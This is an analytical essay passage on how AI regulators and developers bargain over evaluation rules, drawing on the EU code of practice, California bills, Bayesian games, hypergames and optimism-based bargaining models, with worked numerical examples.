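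The EU AI Act lets developers evaluate their own models. It states their duties in broad terms and leaves the details to the voluntary code of practice. The code's risk categories include large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, as well as the weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that the American bills focus on.

The final code goes further than the Act on outside evaluation. CSIS reports that it requires signatories to use third-party evaluators unless their model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find adequate experts.

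The first exception resembles the shortcut in SB 1047's original text, since both use a known safe model to clear a new one. The Californian version was stricter because the new model had to score lower on every benchmark. The exception's similarity test leaves more to judgment, and a model can resemble its predecessor on most tests while being much better at one dangerous task. The second exception is weak because experts are likely to be scarcest for new kinds of danger, where a developer's own evaluation most needs checking.

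Companies objected that the requirement went beyond the Act. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". His reply addressed whether outside testing was needed, but the companies were disputing whether the code could require it. A company could think outside testing useful and still deny that a code can add to legislation. OpenAI took a similar position in 2024, when it supported safe deployment but denied that California should enforce it.

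CSIS describes the final requirement as somewhat reduced in scope after heated debate. This looks more like a compromise under pressure than a response to new evidence, but CSIS doesn't trace the exceptions to particular companies or to a trade over another clause. The code's voluntary status may also have helped the requirement survive, because companies that disliked the code could refuse to sign it, whereas they would have had to stop a statute from passing.

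The code also sets faster deadlines than California for some incidents. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. Anthropic objected in 2024 that a 72-hour deadline would distract people from handling the incident, and that objection would apply more strongly to the two-day limit. The graduated scale at least limits this distraction to the most urgent cases.

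### Bargaining over what a trigger sets off

California's bills kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from February 2024 until SB 53 became law, but almost all the consequences of crossing it changed. Before Trump signed the executive order in Washington, its review became shorter while its procedure for designating models stayed almost the same. In both places, people who objected to a trigger could often accept it once it led to lighter requirements.

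Many of the same people and companies took part in the California and European negotiations, so the two cases confirm each other less than independent cases would. Bengio backed SB 1047 before he helped draft the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, vice-chaired another of the code's working groups and coauthored the report that Newsom commissioned. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta commented on most of these texts. If outside evaluation met the same objections in California and Europe, that is partly because the same companies raised them.

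The letters are also limited evidence of what their writers believed, because they were meant to influence a vote. Anthropic had reason to make its July objections sound firm, because it was asking for amendments. Its August letter is better evidence of its view, because the company admitted doubts that made its support less useful to either side.

Neither negotiation shows how the parties would bargain over a numerical threshold for dangerous capability. SB 1047's original text came closest to setting one. It required developers to rule out hazardous capabilities, but it specified no score and let developers choose the tests. Legislators replaced that rule within five months.

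## Games in which the players disagree about the game

Each side in these negotiations had to guess how the other would react. When Anthropic asked California for amendments, it was guessing that legislators would rather change SB 1047 than lose its support. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, OpenAI had to guess what officials would do if it refused. Game theory is the mathematics of choices like these, where each side's result also depends on what the other does. Most game theory assumes that the players know which game they are playing, or at least start with the same beliefs about what they don't know. Some branches drop that assumption and may suit disputes like the suspension of Fable 5, where officials and the company seem to have misread each other.

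### Best replies and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Suppose a regulator wants to review a model before its release. The regulator can insist or relent, and the developer can comply or hold out. They choose once, at the same time. The payoffs in the table are invented, with the regulator's listed first.

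| | Developer complies | Developer holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator insists | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Regulator relents | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |

Each side does best if it stands firm and the other gives way. The worst result for both is that the developer releases the model anyway and the regulator tries to force it off the market.

A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other player. If the regulator insists, the developer's best reply is to comply and get 2 rather than 1. If the regulator relents, the developer's best reply is to hold out and get 4 rather than 3. In an equilibrium, each player's action is a best reply to the other's, so neither can gain by changing only its own action. This game has two equilibria in which neither player acts at random: the regulator insists and the developer complies, or the regulator relents and the developer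 holds out. The payoffs alone don't determine which one will occur.

Suppose the regulator is unsure whether the developer will comply and puts the probability at *q*. Insisting is then worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, and relenting is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Insisting is better when *q* is above one half. By the same arithmetic, the developer should hold out if it thinks the regulator is more likely than not to relent.

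### Types and the common prior

In real negotiations, players rarely know each other's payoffs. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) models this by having chance first assign each player a "type". Brown University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) define a type as a player's private knowledge, meaning everything relevant that is not common knowledge. Each player knows its own type and assigns probabilities to the other's. This is a Bayesian game, and it is in equilibrium when every type of every player makes a best reply, given the probabilities it assigns.

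Suppose 70 percent of developers are cautious and would comply whatever the regulator did, while 30 percent are defiant and would always hold out. A regulator that knows these proportions but can't tell which type it faces should insist, because insisting is worth 3.1 on average and relenting is worth 2.7. It will clash with a developer three times in ten. Those clashes are bad luck, since the regulator's beliefs are correct.

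*Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) points out that most of the literature also assumes that players' beliefs are consistent with one another. Consistency requires a common prior, which means that every player starts from the same probability distribution. Players can then differ in their opinions only because they have learned different things.

For example, a regulator and a developer both initially think a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. The regulator runs a classified test and gets a result that is nine times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, so its odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. The developer runs a different test and gets a result that is three times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, so its odds fall to 1 to 27, or about 3.6 percent. The regulator's probability is now 14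 times the developer's, although both have reasoned correctly from the same starting point.

### Why two such people can't agree to disagree

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that this disagreement can't survive once both opinions are common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when each person knows it, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Aumann formally defined common knowledge in *Agreeing to Disagree* and used it in his proof, according to Bonanno and Nehring (1997).

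The proof works by averaging. Suppose it is common knowledge that the regulator's probability is 50 percent and the developer's is 3.6 percent. Then both know they are in a certain set of possible situations, and the regulator's evidence leads to 50 percent in every one of them, so the average over the set must be 50 percent. But the developer's evidence leads to 3.6 percent in every one of the same situations, so the average must also be 3.6 percent. This is a contradiction, because the regulator and the developer share a prior, which gives the set only one average.

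In the example, the two sides can reach agreement just by telling each other their percentages, without the regulator revealing any classified questions. The developer knows that the regulator began at 10 percent, and that only evidence with a likelihood ratio of nine could have moved it to 50. It can combine that ratio with its own evidence, and the regulator can do the same with the developer's percentage. If the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons, both sides arrive at odds of 1 to 3, or 25 percent.

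This suggests that the NSA could share some of what it learned from a secret benchmark by giving developers a probability. But the developers would have to believe the number. An official who wants a delay has a reason to say 90 percent, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to say 1 percent. So even opinions stated publicly during a negotiation may never become common knowledge in Aumann's sense.

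Aumann's theorem also covers only opinions about facts, so a regulator and a developer who both arrive at a probability of 25 percent can still disagree about whether to hold a review. Officials and Anthropic remained publicly at odds over how much the Fable 5 bypass unlocked. They may have started from different priors or not trusted each other's statements, or one of them may have reasoned badly.

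### The case for and against a common prior

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists accept that people's tastes are personal but not that their probabilities are, when Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty derives both separately for each decision maker. Morris also argued that a theory that rules out public disagreement is bound to miss important features of the world. People with a common prior could never publicly disagree about anything, yet apparently rational people do so constantly.

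Defenders of the common prior reply that rational people with the same information should hold the same beliefs. Hanson (2006) attributes this argument to Aumann and notes that Morris and the economist Faruk Gul didn't find it compelling. Hanson instead defended common priors by asking where priors come from. An official might realize that she would think like a developer if she had taken a job at a laboratory instead of an agency. If she also thinks that where she happens to work has nothing to do with how dangerous AI models are, she has no good reason to trust her own prior over the developer's. To keep it, she would have to argue that her career taught her something true or that the developer's career misled him.

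There is also a practical reason to keep the common-prior assumption, which is that a theorist who can give each player any prior can explain almost any behavior after the fact. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, a paper inspired partly by Morris, disputes the claim that "anything can happen" without a common prior. Known payoffs do limit the possibilities. If complying always gave the developer a higher payoff, no belief about the regulator could justify holding out. But in the insist-or-relent game, each action is a best reply to some belief, so a theorist could find beliefs to fit any of the four results.

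Allowing different priors seems more realistic for frontier AI. Weather forecasters see thousands of their forecasts tested, and that experience makes their opinions converge. Nobody has comparable experience with catastrophes caused by AI. Even the national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 gave widely different odds that AI would escape human control. Access to different secrets may explain part of that spread, but probably not all.

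### A separate game for each player

Peter Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977. A hypergame contains a perceived game for each player, which is that player's own picture of who is involved, what each can do and what each wants. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) explains that hypergame analysts usually rank the possible results from best to worst instead of giving them exact values. This makes the method easier to apply to history, where results such as losing a war are hard to quantify.

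Bennett and Dando (1982), in *The arms race as a hypergame*, used the approach to model how differing perceptions might drive an arms race. Their earlier study of the fall of France in 1940 is the standard example of a hypergame. The French High Command thought Germany could attack the fortified Maginot Line or come through the north. It didn't consider an attack through the Ardennes because the terrain seemed too difficult. In the game the French thought they were playing, it made sense to send reinforcements north. Trencsenyi (2025), in *Hypergame Rationalisability*, used a computer to search for German beliefs that would explain the attack through the Ardennes, keeping the French view of the game and both sides' preferences fixed. The only solution was that the Germans expected the French to move north. This agrees with Bennett and Dando's assumption that Germany had intelligence about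 the French plan.

Theorists sort hypergames by how much the players know about each other's views of the game. At level 0, everyone sees the same game. At level 1, the players see different games and don't realize it. At level 2, at least one player knows that another sees the game differently, as Germany did in 1940. At level 3, a player also considers what others believe about each other's views, for example when a developer wonders whether officials realize that it thinks they are bluffing. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at level 3, citing evidence that people seldom reason further.

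Analysts usually predict the outcome of a level 1 hypergame by assuming that each player chooses an action that belongs to an equilibrium of the game it perceives, and so makes a best reply to what it expects the other to do. Sasaki and Kijima call the resulting pair of actions a hyper Nash equilibrium. Despite the name, the pair may not be an equilibrium of any game, because an analyst who can see both perceived games has combined two choices that made sense separately.

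### How two wrong pictures produce a clash

Suppose the regulator and developer from the earlier example each know their own payoffs but misread the other's. The regulator thinks complying is always best for the developer, perhaps because it assumes no company would risk a public fight with the government. The developer thinks relenting is always best for the regulator, perhaps because officials talk so much about keeping ahead of China. The table shows the true payoffs and one set of numbers that fits each mistaken belief, again with the regulator's payoff first.

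| Result | True game | Game the regulator sees | Game the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist, comply | 4, 2 | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Insist, hold out | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Relent, comply | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 3 |
| Relent, hold out | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 3, 4 |

In the game as the regulator sees it, the developer does better by complying, whatever the regulator does. The regulator therefore expects compliance, and its best reply is to insist, which should give it a payoff of 4. In the game as the developer sees it, the regulator will relent, so the developer holds out and also expects 4. Neither gives way, and each gets 1. Each has reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief about what the other wants.

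The two sides can reach a standoff even if neither is certain the other will yield. A regulator that is 70 percent sure the developer will comply will insist, and a developer that is 70 percent sure the regulator will relent will hold out. Each expects an average payoff of 3.1 but gets 1. Some bargaining models explain delay by this kind of mutual optimism.

The result changes if only the regulator is mistaken and the developer knows it, which makes this a level 2 hypergame. The developer can see that the regulator will insist, so its best reply is to comply and accept a payoff of 2. The regulator gets 4 because it can't imagine a refusal. A negotiator may therefore gain by pretending not to understand the other side's objections, and an outsider would have trouble telling this from real ignorance.

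### What one clash can prove

The regulator and the developer can also clash when both know the true payoffs. Besides the two equilibria described above, the true game has a third, in which both players act at random. If the developer complies with probability one half, insisting and relenting are each worth 2.5 to the regulator, so it has no preference. If the regulator insists with probability one half, the developer has no preference either. Each of the four outcomes, including the clash, then happens a quarter of the time.

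This model can be useful even if nobody deliberately chooses at random. A decision may depend on which official takes the call or how well the chief executive slept, which makes it look random from outside. The model only requires that the other side can't predict the decision and has the right idea of the odds.

One clash is evidence of misperception, but not proof. In the example, misperception always leads to a clash, while correct beliefs in the random equilibrium lead to one a quarter of the time. Someone who had given misperception a 20 percent chance, with the random equilibrium as the only alternative, should raise that to 50 percent after seeing one clash.

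A clash is stronger evidence when it would be worse for both sides. If a clash gave each player a payoff of −5 instead of 1, then in the random equilibrium the regulator would insist only one time in eight, the developer would hold out just as rarely, and they would clash once in 64 games. This conclusion depends on the exact sizes of the payoffs, but most hypergame studies use only their rankings. *Mixed Extension of Hypergames and Its Applications to Inspection Games*, by Sasaki, Kobayashi and Kijima, adds random choice to hypergames so that payoff sizes can be used too, and applies the method to games between an inspector and the party being inspected.

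Even if an analyst could rule out chance, a single result wouldn't show what the players believed. Trencsenyi showed this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. He asked which beliefs could still lead two players to cooperate. Each player could be selfish, altruistic, hostile or cooperative, and had to guess the other's attitude. Four perceived games made cooperation an equilibrium. Since either player could hold any of the four, 16 hypergames explained the same result.

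The Fable 5 dispute doesn't fit the insist-or-relent table exactly, because the two sides moved in turn and Anthropic complied once it received a formal order. Each side's reported expectations are better evidence of misperception, although we know of them mostly from later, self-interested accounts.

### What Bayesian games can and can't capture

Sasaki and Kijima proved that an analyst can rewrite any simple (level 1) hypergame as a Bayesian game. If one player doesn't know that another is involved, the analyst adds the missing player to the first player's picture of the game and gives it a single action, "non-participation". If a player has overlooked an action, the analyst adds it with a payoff so low that nobody would choose it. The players' pictures then differ only in their payoffs, and the analyst can treat each picture as a type.

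In the insist-or-relent example, the regulator and the developer then each have two types, one for each perceived game. Each player's actual type is certain that the other player sees the game the same way, so both consider the true combination of types impossible. No common prior could produce these beliefs, so the rewritten game is Bayesian but lacks the common prior that most Bayesian models assume.

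Both versions make the same prediction, since an action belongs to a hyper Nash equilibrium exactly when the player's actual type chooses it in some equilibrium of the Bayesian version. *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2016) establishes a similar match for hypergames with higher levels of belief. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on convenience. In a hypergame, an analyst may have to solve only one small game for each player, while the Bayesian version of a hypergame with many levels can require best replies for infinitely many types.

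The Bayesian version is less convincing when a player has never thought of a possibility, which theorists call unawareness. This differs from giving an event a probability of zero, which means the player has considered it and dismissed it. *Knowledge Transfer as a Rational Choice* draws the same distinction, noting that in games with unawareness, players may be unable even to conceive of some relevant part of the game. A hypergame can leave the missing part out of a player's view of the game, but Sasaki and Kijima caution that this doesn't show whether the player dismissed it or never thought of it.

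The difference between dismissing a move and never considering it matters once the move happens. A French general who had considered an attack through the Ardennes and thought it would fail would already have had a view of what came next, while one who had never considered it would have had to work out its consequences during the attack. Similarly, a company that read Executive Order 14409 in June 2026 might have thought the government could either ask for access or do without it, and might not have considered that the government could use export law against the company's foreign users. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic had thought of this.

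Unawareness also affects what the two sides can learn by talking. When the regulator and the developer exchanged probabilities in the earlier example, both knew what they were estimating. They can't exchange probabilities for a dangerous ability that neither has imagined. If only one side has thought of it, asking about it will make the other side aware of it, which may be a reason not to ask.

### How players revise their beliefs after a surprise

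Sasaki and Kijima's *Preservation of Misperceptions* studies what happens when people play a hypergame repeatedly. Its example is a couple who want to go out together but have to choose separately between a boxing match and a concert. He prefers boxing and she prefers music, but he wrongly thinks she has no interest in boxing, and she wrongly thinks he has no interest in music. He goes to the concert to be with her, and she goes to the boxing match to be with him. Both are surprised, so they have a reason to find out what went wrong.

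A theorem about hypergames applies to the regulator and the developer. Suppose that none of the outcomes a hypergame predicts would be an equilibrium if everyone saw the true payoffs. Then no outcome can match what all the players expect, and at least one of them will be surprised. The clash between the regulator and the developer meets this condition, so at least one of them will see an outcome that contradicts its mistaken picture of the game.

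When players are surprised, they learn that they were wrong about something in the game, but not what. After the clash, the regulator might decide that the developer cares less about a public fight than it had thought, that the developer had expected the regulator to back down, or that someone at the company had made a mistake. The right response is different in each case. If the developer only misjudged the regulator's resolve, a clear warning next time might be enough.

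Suppose the regulator begins 90 percent sure that the developer is a compliant type, which complies 95 percent of the time, and gives a 10 percent chance to a stubborn type, which complies 20 percent of the time. The regulator expects compliance with a probability of 87.5 percent, so it insists. After one refusal, it should raise the chance that the developer is stubborn from 10 to 64 percent. It now expects compliance next time with a probability of 47 percent, just below one half, so it relents. A regulator that had been certain the developer was compliant would have treated the refusal as an event with a 5 percent chance and insisted again.

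If the developer has the same beliefs about the regulator, it also gives way in the second round, and each side gets 3. But each sees the other yield and concludes that the other is probably weak after all. The regulator's estimate that the developer will comply rises back to about 75 percent, the developer makes the same calculation, and they clash again in the third round. Both have updated correctly given their assumptions, but each assumes that the other has a fixed character, when the other is also learning.

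People can also learn from someone else's surprise. If OpenAI had expected officials to relent, the suspension of Fable 5 gave it good reason to change its mind without clashing with them itself.

### Wrong beliefs that nothing contradicts

A player can hold a mistaken belief without ever observing anything that contradicts it. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine analyzed this situation in "Self-confirming equilibrium" (1993). In such an equilibrium, each player makes a best reply to its beliefs, which are right about everything the player observes but may be wrong about what would happen if the player tried something else. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, notes that this idea can apply to games with uncertain payoffs even where traditional equilibrium analysis can't.

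Suppose the regulator moves first and the developer sees that move before choosing. With the true payoffs, the developer will comply if the regulator insists, because complying gives it 2 and holding out gives it 1. But if the regulator believes the developer would hold out regardless, it expects 1 from insisting and 2 from relenting, so it relents. The developer then holds out, as the regulator predicted. Insisting would have given the regulator 4, but it will never find that out unless it insists at least once.

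Developers can also act on a belief in a way that keeps it from being tested. OpenAI may have believed in June 2026 that officials would use export law against it if it refused to limit GPT-5.6. Because it complied, nobody knows whether they would have. If every company complies for the same reason, the government may gain a power to block releases even though it would never have used that power, and the companies' belief in it will look well founded.

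A mistake can leave both sides worse off without surprising either of them. One of Sasaki and Kijima's games, relabelled here for pre-deployment review, shows how. A regulator chooses between a quick review and a slow one, and a developer chooses whether to share its test results early or withhold them. If the developer shares and the review is quick, each gets a payoff of 4. But the regulator wrongly thinks that withholding is always best for the developer, so it chooses the slow review. Faced with a slow review, the developer does prefer to withhold, as the regulator expected, and each gets 2. Sasaki and Kijima suggest that a third party may have to correct such a mistake. Even then, each side would have to trust the other to change, because withholding and slow review are still best replies to each other when both sides know the truth.

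Beliefs about danger can also persist because the evidence against them builds up slowly. Suppose a regulator thinks each unreviewed release has a 2 percent chance of causing serious harm, while a developer thinks the chance is practically zero. Even if the regulator is right, there is an 82 percent chance that ten releases will pass without serious harm. An observer who initially thought the two were equally likely to be right would still give the regulator a 45 percent chance after ten such releases.

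## Bargaining with different beliefs, and explanations that do without them

Even when a regulator and a developer know exactly what each other wants, they can fail to reach a deal because both expect to win if they wait.

Suppose they are negotiating over the length of a review, and Congress or a court may later decide the matter for them. Let *V* be what that decision is worth to the winner, with nothing for the loser. The regulator puts its own chance of winning at *p_R*, and the developer puts its own at *p_D*. Waiting costs them *c_R* and *c_D*, for lawyers, lobbying and months without settled rules. The regulator will refuse any deal worth less to it than *p_R* × *V* − *c_R*, and the developer will refuse anything below *p_D* × *V* − *c_D*. A deal can share out only *V*, so one exists only if

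(*p_R* + *p_D* − 1) × *V* ≤ *c_R* + *c_D*.

The left side measures optimism, the amount by which the two parties' combined expectations exceed what there is to divide. Muhamet Yildiz's *Bargaining with Optimism* (2010) gives an equivalent condition for a lawsuit in which the parties disagree about how a judge will rule.

Suppose *V* is 100, *p_R* is 0.7 and *p_D* is 0.6, with waiting costs of 10 for the regulator and 15 for the developer. The regulator insists on at least 60 and the developer on at least 45. These add up to 105, which is more than the 100 available, so there is no deal. Equivalently, optimism is 30 and the costs total only 25. If the developer's estimate falls to 0.5, it will accept 35. Optimism is then 20, and any deal that gives the regulator between 60 and 65 satisfies both.

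Waiting leaves the two sides 75 to share instead of 100, so anyone with a single estimate of the odds would call the failed deal a waste. But neither side has made a mistake given its own forecast, and more courtesy or a more skilled mediator wouldn't help unless one of those forecasts changed.

Whether the two sides settle also depends on how Congress or the court decides. Suppose each side is certain that a judge leans 60–40 its way. If the judge must award everything to one side, each expects to win the full 100, and no deal is possible. If the judge can split the award in proportion, each expects 60, so optimism is 20 and they settle. Yildiz reports that Andreoni and Madoff found this effect in theory and in experiments. This suggests that a court that can only uphold or strike down a review requirement will lead to more fights than one that can shorten the review.

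The two sides can also use their disagreement to make a deal. In the first example, they could agree now that whichever side Congress later favors gets 80 and the other gets 20. The regulator expects 62 from this and the developer expects 56. If the agreement also spares them the losses from waiting, both do better than the 60 and 45 they expect from a fight. For a 30-day review, the terms might be 24 days if Congress endorses mandatory testing and 6 days if Congress rejects it. Yıldız showed in *Bargaining over Risky Assets* that immediate agreement is always a possible equilibrium when the parties can arrange every efficient division, including bets like this one. Each side still has to trust the other to keep the agreement.

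### Why lasting optimism need not delay a deal

Yildiz (2003), in *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, proved that two sides who stay optimistic for longer do not always hold out for longer. In his model, two players divide a dollar that loses value with every round of delay. In each round, one player, chosen at random, makes an offer, and a player's bargaining power comes from making offers.

Suppose two players have two rounds to divide a dollar, which is worth 60 cents in the second round and nothing afterward. Each is certain that it will make the last offer and could then take the whole 60 cents. Each therefore demands at least 60 cents in the first round, and the two demands add up to more than a dollar.

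Now suppose the game lasts four rounds, the dollar loses 40 percent of its value after each round, and both players are still certain that they will make every remaining offer. They won't agree in round three, because each expects to take everything in round four. In round two they foresee this, so they know that if they don't agree, they will wait two more rounds for a prize worth 36 percent of the present one. Whoever makes the offer in round two can therefore give the other player 36 percent and keep 64. In round one, the prospect of that 64 percent is worth about 38 cents to each player. A dollar is enough to give both of them that much, so they agree at once.

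With two more rounds of optimism, they settle. Both know that they will be stubborn later, so waiting would waste too much for either to gain much from it. The general theorem is that two players who expect to remain optimistic for long enough, without learning anything on the way, will agree immediately. They may still refuse to agree near the end of the game, but only for a limited time. If the value shrinks by 1 percent each day, the refusal can last at most 68 days, though they could lose almost half of the value in that time.

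Yildiz limits the 2003 theorem to optimism about one's share of a future agreement, and excludes optimism about walking away, which doesn't require the other side's consent. If officials are sure they could restrict a model under some other law, and the developer is sure a court would let it release the model, they can keep refusing each other however long the negotiation lasts. Congress and the courts are outside options of this sort, so the first condition in this section still applies to them. The 2003 theorem is more useful for talks in which the two sides must eventually agree, such as those over a voluntary testing agreement.

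Deadlines weaken the theorem too. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2014) showed that optimistic players put off a deal until just before a deadline, and that optimism before an election causes a similar delay. If waiting for the deadline reduces a deal's value by 20 percent, two players will hold out when their estimates of their own chances of having the stronger bargaining position on the last day add up to more than 1.25. On this theory, members of Congress who disagreed about who would win the November 2026 elections had a reason to leave frontier AI bills unsettled until afterward, and the end of the session in January is another reason to wait.

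Ali (2006) found that even lasting optimism can cause delay when there are three or more parties. For example, three players who each think they have a 70 percent chance of making the next offer are optimistic enough to cause delay if each round without a deal reduces its value by 5 percent. Talks over a federal trigger involve several agencies and companies, so this result may fit them better than the two-player theorem. But the delay becomes very short if the parties can exchange offers quickly.

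### Waiting to persuade

Optimism causes longer delays when each side expects the other to change its mind. In *Waiting to Persuade*, Yildiz (2004) let the players from his earlier model learn by treating each round as evidence about who will have the bargaining power later. Both players wait because each believes it is in a strong position, and so must also believe that the evidence will probably show this and that the other player will then give in.

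They settle on a date that both could have worked out at the start. Suppose each player begins as confident as if it had already won eight of ten rounds, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1 percent. They will reject every deal for eleven rounds and then agree, having lost about 10 percent of the value. Their estimated chances of winning a round still add up to about 1.29, so they still disagree about who is stronger. They settle because each now has enough experience that another round wouldn't change its estimate much, so waiting is no longer worthwhile. If each had begun as confident as if it had won 80 of 100 rounds, they would have been just as optimistic but would have settled immediately.

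An upcoming evaluation of a model can therefore delay agreement. If the regulator thinks the model is 80 percent likely to be dangerous, the developer thinks 20 percent, and both accept that the test is right nine times out of ten, the regulator sees a 74 percent chance that the test will find danger. That result would raise the developer's estimate from 20 to 69 percent. Allowing for the chance of the opposite result, the regulator expects the developer's estimate to be about 52 percent after the test. By the same arithmetic, the developer expects the regulator's estimate to fall to about 48 percent. Each expects the other to be easier to bargain with after the test, so neither has much reason to compromise now.

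Announcing a better evaluation could therefore stall a negotiation that was close to a deal. Officials could limit the delay by running the test soon, or by agreeing beforehand what each result will lead to. The second option works like the 80–20 bargain above, because each side expects the result to favor it. Once the test is over, the theory predicts a deal even if the two sides still disagree, provided they don't expect to learn much more. But if the test is classified and the developer never sees the result, the regulator can't hope to persuade the developer with it, although officials might still wait to learn the result themselves.

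Parties can also learn from an event's failure to occur. Yildiz's 2010 review describes a model by Thanassoulis in which a seller and a buyer disagree about whether a second buyer will turn up and drive up the price. Each day without one makes both think a second buyer less likely, and they eventually settle. A regulator that expects a serious AI incident to strengthen its bargaining position would be in the seller's position. In the model, a seller who is almost certain that a second buyer will come revises that belief so slowly that the first buyer may give in. A regulator that was almost certain of an incident might likewise get its way sooner than one with doubts.

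### Rival explanations

Two sides that want opposite things can still make a deal. The regulator and developer in the first example want opposite shares of the same 100, but with the same forecasts they would settle to save 25 in costs. A conflict of interest blocks a deal only when no terms are better for both sides than having none. For example, a regulator may get no useful results from a review shorter than 20 days, while any review longer than 10 days leaves the developer worse off than no deal. They would then fail to agree even if they shared every probability estimate. If different beliefs are the obstacle, convincing evidence should bring the two sides closer, whereas a conflict of interest should ease only if the payoffs change, such as through faster testing or compensation for delay. Anthropic moved toward supporting SB 1047 after the bill was amended, which fits a conflict of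 interest better than a difference in beliefs.

Game theorists usually explain delay by *private information*. A developer may know from its own tests that its model is harmless, and hold out to signal this because a developer with worse results couldn't. Or a regulator may propose 30 days because it thinks nine developers in ten would accept, and then face the one that refuses. Delay is only a possibility in these models, and usually some type of player settles at once, whereas delay from optimism is certain and both sides can foresee it. If one side's secret is causing the dispute, sharing it credibly should end the dispute, but people with different priors can go on disagreeing after they have both read all the evidence.

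Private information makes agreement harder as more parties have to consent. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, when each person's gain or loss from it is private. As the number of people grows, the chance that they approve a worthwhile proposal falls toward zero, and this can happen even when everyone knows the proposal is worthwhile. An industry-wide trigger that needed every developer's consent might fail for this reason alone, and a rule that binds companies without their consent would avoid the problem. An explanation based on differing beliefs does not predict this benefit from replacing a voluntary program with a statute.

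A developer might agree with officials about the danger and the value of a test, and still refuse to hand over its model because it doesn't trust them to keep the review fair. Suppose a fair review is worth 10 to the developer, and one that drags on or leaks its secrets is worth minus 40. It will cooperate only if it thinks the review is at least 80 percent likely to be fair. If both sides put the chance at 70 percent, the deal fails even though they agree. More evidence about the model won't help, but a deadline after which the developer may release it, or a court that can punish leaks, might. David Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary framework could become mandatory, which is a worry of this kind.

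*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) contains the closest formal treatment, though its players are two states. One will gain a decisive advantage from AI, and the other can't tell whether it would abuse that advantage. Both start with the same prior about whether it would. The paper compares four ways for the first state to show restraint, including "tying hands", which means making a commitment that would hurt it to break, and accepting a loss up front. A regulator could similarly accept penalties for a late review. It would not need to if the developer objected only that the model is harmless.

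A developer may also refuse a deal because other governments are watching. In the example where the two sides could settle, they had only 5 to gain between them. Suppose that giving way would make six other governments each 20 percentage points more likely to demand a concession that would lose the developer 5. The developer's expected loss is then 6, which is more than the deal is worth to both sides together, so the deal fails even though nobody has changed their forecast about Congress. If reputation is the reason, we should expect a company to be more flexible in a confidential deal than in a public one, and tougher with the first government that asks than with the last. Differences of belief about a model give no reason to expect either pattern.

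Regulators have reputations to protect as well. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models an inspector who may lack the capacity to do the job and a firm that may not be committed to obeying the rules. An audit that finds nothing improves both reputations, while the absence of an audit is evidence only about the inspector. An agency with few testers might therefore insist on reviewing a model it expects to be harmless, only to show that it is able to carry out a review.

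Reputation can be hard to tell apart from optimism. Yildiz's 2003 theorem assumes that the players know each other's beliefs. He noted that if they didn't, each would try to seem more optimistic than it was, because optimistic players get better terms. So a company's public confidence that it would win in court is weak evidence of what its lawyers have told it.

*Domestic politics* can stop a deal that would suit both negotiators, since an official may lose more from seeming weak than the agency would gain from a review. On this account, negotiations should follow elections, firings and party lines more closely than test results, and an official's position should change when her boss does. Politico's report that President Trump postponed his executive order partly because several chief executives couldn't attend the signing fits this explanation much better than it fits a disagreement about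 cyber capabilities. But a stall before an election is weak evidence for domestic politics, because Simsek and Yildiz's optimistic players would wait too. Each side's forecast of the election, made before the vote, would help separate the two explanations. If both sides had expected the same winner, Simsek and Yildiz's election effect couldn't explain the stall.

One of these causes can make another worse. A developer that distrusts a regulator will also discount the regulator's evidence, so a commitment problem can prolong a difference in beliefs.

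### Existing models of AI regulators and developers

Theorists have modeled AI regulation as a game since at least 2022, usually assuming that the players understand the game. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) uses a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds as best it can after seeing that move. In the model, companies want to earn as much as possible from AI, while regulators want to reduce its risks without discouraging innovation. Either side can lead. The paper matches one order of moves to civilian uses and the other to military and safety-critical uses, and suggests that the choice could depend on how capable the systems are.

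In the insist-or-relent game, whoever leads gets the equilibrium it prefers. The two sides don't clash, because the leader knows the follower's payoffs and correctly predicts the reply. The framework is therefore more useful for designing rules than for explaining a dispute like the one over Fable 5.

Evolutionary game theory doesn't require players to work out their best reply. Instead, strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population and others die out. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models four populations: developers, regulators, users and commentators. Developers can pay extra to make a safe product, regulators can pay to enforce the rules properly, and commentators can pay to investigate before advising users. The researchers conclude that the media can act as a "soft" regulator, but only if the costs and rewards of good reporting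 are right.

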